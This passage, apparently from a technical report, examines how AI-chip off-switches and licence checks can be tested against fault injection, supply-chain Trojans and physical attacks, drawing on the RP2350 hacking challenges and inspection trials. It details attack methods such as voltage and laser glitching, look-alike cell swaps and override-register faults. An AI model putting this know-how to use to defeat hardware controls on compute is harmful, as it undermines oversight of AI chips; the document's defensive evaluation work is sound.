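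Chen and Oswald also used the same connection to raise the voltage far beyond its limit, permanently destroying two processors within seconds. For an honest data centre, this would be the worst kind of false stop, because no new licence could reverse it. Supermicro told them that its next generation of boards resists the attacks because the controller verifies its firmware and the board filters voltage commands. The connection existed because several parts of the server shared a bus, and testing the processor alone would not have revealed it.

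These results don't carry over to every chip. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of such attacks, notes that some chips give the operating system no direct access to voltage and frequency, and that a device's peculiarities can make the attack difficult or impossible. Murdock and colleagues found that the software setting had no effect on the voltage of one Intel server processor they tried.

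### What is known about GPUs

No published study appears to report a campaign like the AMD one against the security module of a data-centre AI chip. Researchers have disturbed the timing of CPUs and GPUs through their power-management features, according to *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025). Much recent work on faults and AI concerns the results of AI programs rather than hardware locks. For example, *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) applies voltage and clock glitches to a learning algorithm.

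*Faults That Fortify*, which does not study attacks either, reports that when a GPU runs slightly below its normal voltage, the faults appear mainly as small errors in its arithmetic. AI models can often tolerate such errors, so a disturbance strong enough to upset the licence check may not ruin the owner's computing. In Petrie's design, the owner could also limit the disturbance to the time when the chip is loading an allowance, then restore the normal voltage and compute without errors.

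Administrators of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can change clock speeds and power limits within the range the firmware allows. A tester should find out whether anything, including altered firmware or the controller on the GPU board, can push the chip outside that range. In some Nvidia servers, that controller has had flaws that let an administrator of the BMC take it over. Given the Supermicro result, a tester could reasonably check whether the controller can command the voltage regulators and whether the regulators enforce their own limits.

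### Repeated checks, random delays and redundant copies

Some defences require more than one successful fault. For example, a chip can check the licence twice and compute only if both checks pass. If a glitch has a 0.1% chance of defeating each check, and the two outcomes are independent, an attacker defeats both about once in a million tries. At three seconds a try, the expected time rises from under an hour for one check to about 35 days for both. But the outcomes may not be independent, because conditions that favour the first fault may also favour the second, or a single long disturbance may cover both checks. If a glitch that defeated the first check had a 10% chance of defeating the second, the expected time would be less than nine hours. Testers therefore have to measure how often an attack defeats both checks together, because multiplying the separate rates can greatly overstate the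 protection.

Random delays make a check harder to hit with a glitch. If the check can fall in any of 100 equally likely time slots, a glitch aimed at one slot works about a hundredth as often. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would then need about 100,000 attempts, or three and a half days. In the AMD study, the researchers timed their glitches from the traffic between the processor and its memory chip, and a random delay after that traffic would have made the timing much less certain. The delay helps less if some other signal, such as a change in power use, reveals when the check starts, and it doesn't help at all if the attacker can disturb the random-number generator so that the delay is always the same.

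The OpenTitan simulations counted how many faulty gates an attacker would need to defeat redundant encodings, which store a decision in several bits. Laboratory results show why that number can be misleading. When Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage, some multiplications had one to five neighbouring bits wrong, and others had all of the leading bits wrong. One late signal can affect many output bits, and a drop in voltage slows all copies of a circuit at once. Three identical copies on the same power supply could therefore make the same mistake, and a vote among them would then accept the wrong result.

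The fairest way to measure any of these defences is to build protected and unprotected versions of the circuit on the same test chip. The tester then attacks both, searching separately for the best attack settings for each. Reusing the settings that worked on the unprotected version would make the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker would look for new ones.

### Glitch detectors and false alarms

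The glitch detector that He and colleagues designed contains a chain of gates that tunes its own delay to match the chip's clock. If an attacker alters the clock, or slows the gates by changing the voltage or temperature, the delay no longer matches the clock and the circuit raises an alert within the same clock cycle. An adjustable acceptance window allows for the small variations of normal operation. Widening it reduces false alerts but increases the chance of missing an attack.

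The designers built the detector on a test chip with 65-nanometre features and tried 12 basic types of clock glitch, running 100 trials of each type at each window setting. A pair of detectors caught every glitch when the window was at most about four-fifths as wide as the glitch. Once the window was as wide as the glitch, the detectors couldn't tell eight of the 12 types from ordinary variation. The detector also caught small voltage dips, radio-frequency interference on the power supply, and rapid heating and cooling. The designers lacked the equipment to test electromagnetic pulses but expect them to act much like voltage glitches.

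Under the $3/n$ rule, a detector that misses no glitches of one type in 100 trials could still have a 3% miss rate for that type. At that rate, an owner who can try 1,100 times an hour would evade the detector 33 times an hour, although an undetected glitch doesn't necessarily cause a useful fault. The owner would also search for the glitch shapes that the detector handles worst. Buhren and Krachenfels make this point about detectors in general, including one that Nvidia has patented, in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other. They call Nvidia's approach promising, but a patent doesn't show that the circuit is in any product.

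A laser can flip a bit without changing any delays, so a timing detector may miss it. Light or current sensors can detect the attack instead. He and colleagues cite designs that add between 3% and 28% to a circuit's area, and argue that these are sufficient against most laser attacks. An AI chip with thousands of scattered security blocks would need sensors scattered across it too.

The value of a detector depends heavily on what the chip does after an alert. Suppose a glitch succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the detector catches 99% of all glitches, successful or not. If the chip resets after each alert, the attacker needs about 100,000 attempts, or three and a half days. If it locks itself permanently after ten alerts, the attacker gets roughly ten attempts at each chip and unlocks about one chip in 10,000. For this limit to work, the chip would have to record each alert before the attacker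 could cut the power. An honest owner's chip would also lock itself within ten months if it had one false alarm a month.

Space and power are unlikely to rule detectors out. A version of the same detector laid out for 28-nanometre technology takes up 459 square micrometres, so 10,000 of them would cover about 4.6 square millimetres, or 0.6% of an H100-sized chip. False alarms are a bigger worry because the detectors make so many comparisons. He and colleagues warmed their test chip slowly from −40 to 125 °C and saw no false alarms. At the stated rate of two degrees a minute, this takes about 82 minutes, during which one detector makes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ comparisons. By the $3/n$ rule, the false-alarm rate could still be $6 \times 10^{-12}$ per comparison. A chip with 10,000 detectors running at 1.7 billion cycles a second makes $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ comparisons every second, so it would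 raise about 100 false alarms in that time. A rate that high is unlikely, but a test of this length can't exclude it.

To measure the rate of false stops, a manufacturer would have to run many chips for a long time under realistic conditions, with workloads that start and stop abruptly and so make the supply voltage swing. Suppose the operator of 10,000 chips could accept one false stop a day across the data centre. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take 30,000 chip-days without a false stop, for example 1,000 chips for a month. The window must stay at the same setting throughout this test and the attack trials. Otherwise the manufacturer could measure detection with a narrow window and false stops with a wide one, and report two good results even though no chip achieves both at one setting.

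## Looking for supply-chain tampering

The attacks described so far target correctly built chips. A supply-chain attacker instead tampers with the disable path before delivery. An owner who wants to run chips without licences might arrange this through an accomplice at a supplier, and a hostile state might do it to gain a hidden way to stop a rival's chips. Testers have to find the change without knowing what it does, and it may be in only a few chips out of thousands.

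### Seven places to tamper

| Stage | Who could tamper | Chips affected | Test most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | A designer, or a supplier of ready-made circuits or design software | Every chip of the model | Independent review of the code and netlist |
| Fabrication | A factory employee, or someone who intercepts the files on their way there | Every chip, or a batch made with separate masks | Microscope images compared with the layout |
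| Packaging | A packaging contractor | One chip to a whole batch | X-rays for extra or exchanged parts; opening some samples |
| Key programming | An operator of the programming station | Any chip that passes through it | Reading back keys and settings; trying licences signed with the wrong key |
| Firmware signing | An employee with access to the signing key | Every chip that installs the release | Rebuilding the firmware from its source and comparing the two |
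| Board assembly | A contract manufacturer | One batch to a whole product line | Photographs, X-rays and electrical comparison with a reference board |
| Shipping | A courier, warehouse worker or thief | One crate to a whole delivery | Seals, and a check of each chip's identity on arrival |

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that a Trojan in the chip's own circuits has to be inserted before packaging. The paper rates the threat from conspiracies between designers, manufacturers and integrators, the engineers who combine a company's own circuits with bought-in ones. All three together score 10 out of 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6, because a designer knows the circuit well enough to pick a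 trigger that almost never occurs by accident. The scores rank the threats but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Rekhi and colleagues also expect a manufacturer's Trojan to be easier to find because it needs extra circuitry, but later work described below shows that swapping two or three existing gates can be enough.

A malicious operator at the key-programming station can compromise a chip without changing its circuit. If the issuer's public key is in one-time-programmable memory, the operator can write a different key there or add a second one. A chip with a second key still accepts genuine licences, so a tester who tries only genuine licences will pass it. The operator can also leave a debug mode open, which a tester can find by reading back the settings. Copying a chip's secret key leaves no trace on the chip. The manufacturer can reduce that risk by having each chip generate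 its own secret key internally, so the station never handles it.

### What electrical tests can find

The cheapest test is to give every chip an expired licence and a forged one, and check that it rejects both. This does not damage the chip, and it will expose any Trojan that always accepts a licence. A careful attacker would therefore make the Trojan activate only on a trigger, such as a particular 64-bit number in the licence file. Trying every possible number at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

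A tester can also measure a chip's power use or timing to look for signs of added circuitry. This typically works only if the Trojan is no more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). On a chip with 80 billion transistors, the smallest Trojan that could typically be detected would have 8 million transistors, enough for 200 of Petrie's security blocks. For a security module with its own power supply and only a million transistors, the limit would be about 100 transistors. Instruments may have improved since 2015, but finding a change of two gates in a whole AI chip would require an enormous improvement.

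Designers can add circuits that check the chip for alterations. The same paper points out that a malicious factory could alter those circuits too.

### The Puschner trial

Physical inspection compares the finished chip with its design, so it can find a Trojan that has not yet been triggered. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues published one of the few open trials of the method, in which a red team made changes and a blue team looked for them.

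The trial used four chips that Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed during his doctorate. They were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing processes. Chips like these consist largely of standard cells, small circuits that each perform a simple logical operation and that the designer picks from a library for the process. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, which produces the same kind of mismatch between files and chips. The blue team did not know what he had changed or where.

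The blue team exposed the chips' lowest layers chemically and mechanically, then took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the layout and compared the two cell by cell. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single speck of dust could hide a row of cells.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It found every change on the three older chips and missed three on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million.

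*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the images with a new method. The comparison covers the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another.

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
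| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Six changes per chip are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Detecting three of the six at 28 nanometres is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

The 2026 method uses vias, vertical metal contacts that appear as bright dots in the images. It combines up to 50 examples of each type of cell into a clean template, then checks whether another template fits a cell better than the one the layout specifies. For the 28-nanometre chip, the laptop computation and manual checking took little more than a day. The method did badly on the 65-nanometre images because it mistook bright blemishes for vias. It found all 24 changes, but a method that misses up to about 12% of changes could also have done that by luck. Dorschel and colleagues also worked from published data with known answers, whereas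 the blue team in 2023 had to search without knowing the answers.

### Cells that look alike

The red team in 2023 chose its replacement cells more or less at random. A real attacker would choose ones that looked like the originals. To see how easy this would be, Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair in the 65-nanometre library was 97% similar.

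Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. In the 28-nanometre images, for example, some inverters look the same as some buffers. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the value on unchanged. An attacker could swap one for the other at the right place in a licence check to turn "reject" into "accept".

To demonstrate the danger, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges always grant permission, without changing the wiring. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processors, but they could tell from existing images of the same cells that an inspector using this method would miss the change. A functional test could still expose this Trojan, because it is always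 active. A Trojan activated by a trigger would need many more altered cells, so an inspector would have more changes to find under the microscope.

To fix this, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine types of cell in the five matching pairs, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013%, its delays by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble anything that belonged in the design. A company with access to the library's files can look for matching pairs without photographing a chip. For an AI chip with an off-switch, someone would have to do this before the layout was finished.

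### Whether imaging reaches AI chips

The H100 is made with a process its manufacturer calls 4-nanometre. Such names no longer correspond to a particular measurement, but the H100's features are much smaller than those of any chip in the trial. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. Their evidence comes from one library at 28 nanometres, so for AI chips this is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

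Imaging a chip is slow even if the images are sharp enough. Suppose a microscope records pixels one nanometre wide and spends two microseconds on each. One square millimetre then has $10^{12}$ pixels and takes about 23 days. A single layer of an H100 covers 814 square millimetres, so it would take one microscope 52 years. Pixels five nanometres wide would cut this to about two years but would blur the finest details.

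Larger chips also produce more false alarms. If an AI chip had five billion standard cells (an invented but plausible number) and the software wrongly flagged one in 3,000, people would have to examine about 1.7 million cells. At a minute each, that would take one person about 14 years of full-time work.

Inspectors could save most of this effort by imaging only the security module. Imaging a guarded processor that fitted into one square millimetre would take 23 days per layer at the finest setting. Petrie's 10,000 scattered blocks would cover about four square millimetres in total, so imaging them would take about three months per layer. But an inspector who imaged only the blocks couldn't confirm that they control every path through the chip.

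Images of the lowest layers also leave out the wiring above them, where an attacker could reroute a signal without touching any cell. Software can trace the metal lines in microscope images, but it usually needs adjusting for each manufacturing process. In *SAMSEM*, Paar, Fischer and colleagues (2026) propose a more general tool for tracing these lines.

X-ray imaging can show a chip's layers without removing them one at a time, and it has reached the necessary sharpness in small samples. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes using a Swiss particle accelerator to image part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of four nanometres. The researchers had to cut out a sample less than five micrometres across. The institute has also imaged a chip from a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of about 19 nanometres, using a technique for flat objects that doesn't require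 cutting out a sample.

Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to access but produce much less sharp images. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours using the machine's earlier detector. At the new speed, scanning all the circuitry of an H100 would take more than 7,000 years, assuming it occupies a layer ten micrometres thick, and the machine would still not resolve the transistors.

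Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an inspector can photograph certain chips through the back while they are still on the circuit board. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) proposes this as a non-destructive check. The images are too coarse to identify individual cells on a modern chip, but they may show whether someone has replaced the whole chip or added a large block of circuitry.

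So the available instruments can resolve features the size of those on an AI chip, but only over small areas. No published trial appears to have repeated the 2023 contest on a whole chip made with one of these processes, and the contest's detection rates can't be assumed to hold for such a chip.

### How many chips to inspect

Because a thorough inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of the chips is altered and inspection always recognises an altered chip, the chance that a random sample of $n$ includes at least one is

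$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

For a 95% chance of finding one, the sample has to be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

This gives 299 chips when 1% are altered. If inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability $r$, $rf$ replaces $f$ in both formulas. The table shows the sample size needed for 95% confidence.

| Share of chips altered | Recognition 100% | Recognition 90% | Recognition 50% |
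|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 |

A Trojan is easiest to find when it is in every chip, since one good inspection may be enough. The figures in the top row are too optimistic for imperfect inspection because they are calculated as if each failure to recognise the Trojan were independent. If dust hides the Trojan on one sample, a second sample helps because the dust won't be in the same place. But if the attacker used a look-alike cell, inspectors will miss it in every chip for the same reason, so inspecting more samples won't help.

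Destructive sampling quickly becomes impractical when Trojans are rare. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 299 samples would cost about $9 million, and imaging one layer of a one-square-millimetre security module on each would take a single microscope nearly 19 years. If ten chips in a shipment of 10,000 were altered, a buyer would have to destroy about 2,600 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. (The formula gives a higher figure, 2,995, because it assumes an unlimited supply.) If only one chip were altered, the buyer would have to destroy 9,500 for the same chance.

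An attacker who knows that buyers inspect only a sample will alter as few chips as possible. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a factory that uses a separate mask to put a Trojan into a small part of a batch of bank cards, so that a buyer who takes apart a few cards will probably find nothing. The paper proposes examining chips by their magnetic fields, which leaves them intact and so could in principle cover a whole batch. Its experiments used programmable chips as stand-ins for manufactured ones.

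How well random sampling detects tampering with an off-switch depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to run 5,000 unlicensed chips from a shipment of 10,000 has to alter half of them, and five random samples would have a 97% chance of exposing the scheme. A spy who wants to stop one important machine may need to alter only a few chips. The buyer also has to sample the right group of chips. A state that planned to shut down one rival's data centres could alter every chip sent to that rival and no others. These might be only 0.1% of the factory's output, so the rival should sample the chips it receives rather than rely on tests at the factory.

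The buyer must choose the samples at random, after delivery. If the supplier chooses them, or knows in advance which serial numbers the inspectors will test, the sampling arithmetic no longer applies.

Testers can record each sample's power use and timing before they take it apart. If the images show no tampering, they can compare the rest of the shipment against these measurements, though this will only detect changes large enough to affect power use or timing.

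### The need for a trusted design

Inspectors can confirm that a chip matches its layout, but not that the layout is safe. If a designer put a Trojan in the original files, or a bought-in circuit already contained one, the chip will still match the layout. Rekhi and colleagues rate this threat highest. An accidental flaw in the licence check would also pass inspection. Reviewers have to find both Trojans and mistakes of this kind in the design itself, with the methods used on OpenTitan.

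The reference layout also needs protection, because someone who can alter both the file sent to the factory and the designer's archived copy can make a tampered chip pass. A company can guard against this by storing a hash of the approved layout somewhere that neither the design team nor the factory controls. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that companies authenticate file deliveries, strictly limit access and keep a traceable record of changes before they spend money on microscopes. One employee with access to the files could carry out a cell-swapping attack.

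An outside inspector needs the layout too, and manufacturers treat layouts as trade secrets. A foreign buyer worried that an American chip contains a hidden off-switch would therefore have trouble checking. Even after obtaining the layout and confirming that the chip matched it, the buyer would have to show that a design with billions of transistors contains no secret command.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a country should always distrust digital chips it did not make and assemble itself, even after inspecting them. Cankaya notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He also cites Trojans that add no gates and leave the layout unchanged, because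 they alter only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. Special microscope methods can reveal some of these Trojans, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it would be expensive and difficult to cover a whole chip this way.

Cankaya proposes that each country use its own processors to check the same records and then compare the results. This works for monitoring, where a disagreement can start an investigation, but it is harder to apply to an off-switch. If a chip needed permission from two security modules made by rival countries, either country could stop it, but if permission from either module were enough, a Trojan in one of them could keep the chip running.

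### Seals, custody and guards

After inspectors accept a chip, someone has to make sure it isn't altered or swapped. A tamper-evident seal shows whether someone has opened a crate or server. Inspectors can check every seal without destroying the hardware, so they don't have to rely on a sample. But a seal can't reveal tampering that happened before it was applied, and it's useful only if an attacker can't replace it with a convincing copy.

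Testers can directly measure how well inspectors detect resealed crates. They have a skilled team open and reseal some crates, mix these with untouched crates that have been through normal shipping, and ask inspectors to tell them apart. The test gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. Even if inspectors identify all of 100 resealed crates, they might still miss 3% in practice. False alarms could be common, because warehouse handling can also damage seals. Cankaya warns that an attacker may count on investigators to dismiss evidence of tampering as a malfunction, but that a treaty could collapse if its members treated every fault as cheating. He wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate.

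A chain of custody is a record of who held the hardware at each stage, with a signature at every handover. It costs little, covers the whole journey, and helps investigators trace a problem to one warehouse or contractor, but it is only as reliable as the people who sign. The chip can provide better evidence by signing a random challenge with its secret key at each handover, which makes it hard to substitute a different chip. This check doesn't reveal changes to the board around the chip, and it fails if someone copied the key during programming.

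Custody also has to continue after delivery. In the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS describes, the inspectors' observations were correct on the day, but the chips were removed afterwards.

Physical guarding closes this gap but costs much more. In Cankaya's scheme, the parties continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, and they inspect seals and selected components at random. The guards and inspectors come from different backgrounds and watch each other, so an attacker would have to corrupt several people. Cankaya considers guarding necessary because he doesn't expect seals or other anti-tamper technology to stop a highly capable state soon.

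These measures work partly by deterrence. An owner can fail thousands of times to glitch a chip without consequences, but a supplier caught tampering once may lose its business. Even a modest chance of detection accumulates over repeated attempts. If each tampered shipment has a 10% chance of discovery, an attacker who sends 22 of them has a 90% chance of being caught at least once. Cankaya adds that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the equipment, so their first real attempt may be a good one. Deterrence can work on a contractor or treaty member that wants to keep its reputation, but it has little effect on a smuggler with a shell company.

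## Public hacking challenges and what an unclaimed prize shows

A manufacturer can hire experts to attack its chip, or it can offer a prize to anyone who breaks it. A winning attack reveals a flaw, but if nobody wins, the manufacturer may be tempted to advertise the chip as secure. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, offered such a prize in August 2024. Nobody had claimed it after a month, but by the following January the company knew of five ways to break the chip.

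### A secret in a one-dollar chip

The target was the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) that sells for about a dollar. In *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, stacksmashing and nsr, two of the people who broke it, call it one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences against fault injection. Its secure boot feature is meant to let it start only software with a valid signature. The chip has four glitch detectors, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. A helper circuit called the redundancy coprocessor compares duplicate values, checks that the program's steps run in order and adds random delays.

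Raspberry Pi challenged contestants to extract a 128-bit secret from the one-time-programmable memory of a locked chip. *Security through transparency* explains that the company wanted to find weaknesses before customers used the chip widely in secure products. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed within a month. When nobody did, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

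Raspberry Pi also made the attackers' work easier. According to *Security Highlight* (2025), an article from the test-equipment maker Keysight, the company published the chip's start-up code. Its partner, the security firm Hextree, designed a test board with easy access to the power supply and clock.

Four valid entries arrived before the new deadline. The rules promised one prize for the best attack, but Raspberry Pi paid all four winners the full prize, $80,000 in total. Hextree, which the company had commissioned to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack outside the contest, and all five attacks required physical access.

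### A power fault that hid the real settings

Aedan Cullen's attack is the most relevant to an off-switch. Each time the RP2350 starts, a small circuit reads permanent settings that determine which processors may run and whether debugging is allowed. Because the designers knew that a power fault could corrupt this reading, they made the circuit also read a known value and treat the settings as untrustworthy if that value was wrong.

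The memory has its own power supply. If that supply fails just after the circuit has read the known value, the memory may keep returning that value, and the circuit then accepts it in place of the real settings. The known value happens to correspond to settings that permit debugging and disable both of the chip's processor types, Arm and RISC-V. The setting that disables Arm takes precedence, so the chip starts its RISC-V processors, which secure boot should have kept off. An attacker can then read the secret through the debugging connection.

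Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* warns customers that they cannot turn these features off once they have turned them on. Cullen left the stored bits unchanged, but he only needed the chip to misread them once.

An AI chip could have the same weakness if a permanent setting told it whether to require a licence. A manufacturer might well choose such a setting so that it could sell one design in both licensed and unlicensed markets. An owner who made the chip misread the setting at start-up would not have to forge a licence or defeat the signature check. The safest remedy is to build the licence requirement into the circuit, with no setting. If there must be a setting, every value that a failing memory is likely to return, such as all zeros, all ones or the last value read, should mean "licence required". Testers can check this by simulation before the chip is made.

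### Five attacks compared

The table classifies the five attacks. The costs come from Keysight and *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), except the electromagnetic figure, which is the general range from the survey by Liu and colleagues. *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the equipment and preparation that each attack needs.

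| Finder and method | How the protection failed | Access | Cost | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen, supply voltage | The chip accepted a check value as its settings | Specially prepared chip on a bench | Well under $1,000 for equipment | Changed circuit |
| Muench, supply voltage | One skipped instruction let unsigned software start | Chip on a bench | Relatively low | New start-up code; older chips can disable the feature |
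| Courdesses, laser | The chip checked one piece of software and ran another | Chip with its back ground open | Under €1,000 for equipment | New start-up code |
| Hextree, electromagnetic pulse | Two faults left the secret unlocked | Coil above the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 for equipment | New start-up code; older chips can disable USB loading |
| IOActive, microscope | An image revealed stored bits | Dismantled chip | $200 to $600 an hour to rent | None in the chip; customers can store secrets differently |

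Marius Muench attacked the code that restarts the chip. One special kind of restart runs software at a chosen address without checking its signature, and only software that has already passed the check should be able to request it. The designers had hardened against faults the code that accepts restart commands, but a later function relied on that code having worked correctly. Skipping either of two instructions in the later function was enough to trigger the special restart. Keysight, which simulates such faults for chip designers, says that 20 lines of code can easily contain 20 opportunities for this kind of attack.

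Muench said his attack took several months and involved many dead ends. Once someone has found such an attack, repeating it takes much less work. *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico* reports that a home-made voltage set-up succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, and that about 50 attempts should be enough. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 72% after 50 attempts and 95% after 119. Keysight says an attacker could build either voltage attack into a modchip, a small added circuit that injects the fault automatically. Modchips typically cost under $100, which would add very little to the price of an AI chip.

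The laser attack shows how quickly equipment costs can fall. Kévin Courdesses built his laser system from scratch and, writing as courk (2025), published the manufacturing files in *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* so that others could use them. He chose a laser because it would not set off the glitch detectors.

The microscope result was only partial when Raspberry Pi announced it. Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive removed the chip's layers down to its lowest wiring and scanned the memory with a beam of ions. Programmed bits look brighter, but the memory's cells share contacts in pairs, so a bright spot means only that at least one bit of the pair is a 1. If both bits are random, a dark spot shows that both are 0, while a bright spot leaves three possibilities. A 128-bit key stored entirely in such pairs would still have about 76 unknown bits on average, too many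 to guess. But if each key bit is paired with a blank bit instead, the image shows the whole key.

Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method and then one to two days per chip. At eight hours a day and $400 to $600 an hour for the machine and an operator, attacking each chip would cost at most about $3,200 to $9,600. The method destroys the chip, so an owner can't use it to keep that chip running, and Petrie's basic security block contains no secret to extract. The method could still expose an attestation key, which would let another machine pose as the destroyed chip. If many chips shared one key, an owner could get it by destroying just one.

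### What the maker learned

Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its defences. Its glitch detectors were less effective than it had believed, attackers could reliably cause several faults even when the timing was uncertain, and laser attacks were cheaper and simpler than it had assumed.

The attackers got past the detectors in different ways. *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, explains that the designers had tuned the detectors for the chip's normal clock, but the code Muench attacked runs from a slower one. Hextree's electromagnetic pulses affected such a small area that detectors at fixed points could miss them. An AI chip is well over a hundred times larger than the RP2350, so a handful of detectors would leave far more of it uncovered. Hextree also found that even at the highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make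 an attack feasible with some effort.

Raspberry Pi describes Hextree's double fault as reasonably reliable, which is another reason not to multiply the success rates of separate faults. Hextree also showed that an attacker could detect the coprocessor's random delays by measuring the chip's emissions or power use, which would help the attacker time an attack despite the delays.

Nearly a year after the chip's release, the company began selling a corrected revision called A4. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the engineers changed only some of the wiring layers, including those that hold the start-up code. A4 fixes all four fault attacks but not the microscope attack. To counter that attack, the company recommends storing each secret bit as a pair, either 01 or 10, because both look the same in the image.

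Muench and colleagues attribute three of the four fixes to an intermediate revision, A3, and one to A4. Raspberry Pi planned to use about 30,000 A3 chips in its own boards, and those boards would keep one of the flaws. The company had already sold more than half a million boards by the time A4 appeared. A maker of AI chips that followed the same timetable could have a year's production in customers' hands before it shipped a corrected circuit.

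Another attack has since defeated A4's protections. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how a laser restored debugging on an A4 chip after its owner had permanently disabled debugging. Ledger Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The researchers set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity and still recovered a secret from the permanent memory.

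The chip stores its "disable debugging" setting in eight copies, so changing the stored setting would take several faults. It also has a register that lets trusted software override the setting. Ledger Donjon located this register by the faint light that working transistors emit, then used the laser to set the two bits needed for the override. The eight copies gave no protection because the attack bypassed the stored setting. An off-switch with a maintenance override could fail in the same way, however carefully it stored its licence.

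Ledger Donjon puts the cost of its equipment at about $250,000. That is the cost of a well-equipped laboratory, not the minimum needed for the attack, so it doesn't show that the revision made an attack hundreds of times more expensive than the cheap ones on the original chip. Courdesses built a laser system for much less, though it might not be precise enough for this attack.

### The second challenge

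In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000, this time for a side-channel attack, in which the attacker works out a secret from a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. The target was the code that decrypts software with the AES cipher as the chip starts. The code splits sensitive values into random parts and shuffles the order of its operations, so that an attacker learns as little as possible from the measurements.

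Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2025) offered the prize to the first person or team to succeed within three months. Hextree again supplied test boards (Hextree, *The RP2350 Hacking Challenge*). Nobody won in that time, so Raspberry Pi extended the challenge to the end of 2025 (Raspberry Pi, *RP2350 hacking challenge 2*).

About six months after the launch, the company made the task easier by removing the shuffling and leaving only the splitting, as Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* explains. Its own engineers could distinguish an all-zeros key from an all-ones key, but they could not use the difference to narrow the search for a real key. The company eventually moved the deadline to 31 October 2026 and does not appear to have announced a winner since.

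Removing a defence is a good way to learn more from a challenge. If the weakened version survives, the full version is probably at least as strong. If it is broken, the designers learn how much they were depending on the shuffling. The result would still apply to only one route to the key, because the rules exclude microscope attacks on the memory, which could let an attacker read the key directly without measuring the cipher.

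### DARPA's remote bounty

From July to October 2020, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, let outsiders attack a set of processor designs over the internet. It had funded several teams to design processors that stop software from exploiting weaknesses in hardware. The processors ran on reprogrammable chips in Amazon's cloud, so the attackers could not disturb the voltage or open a chip package.

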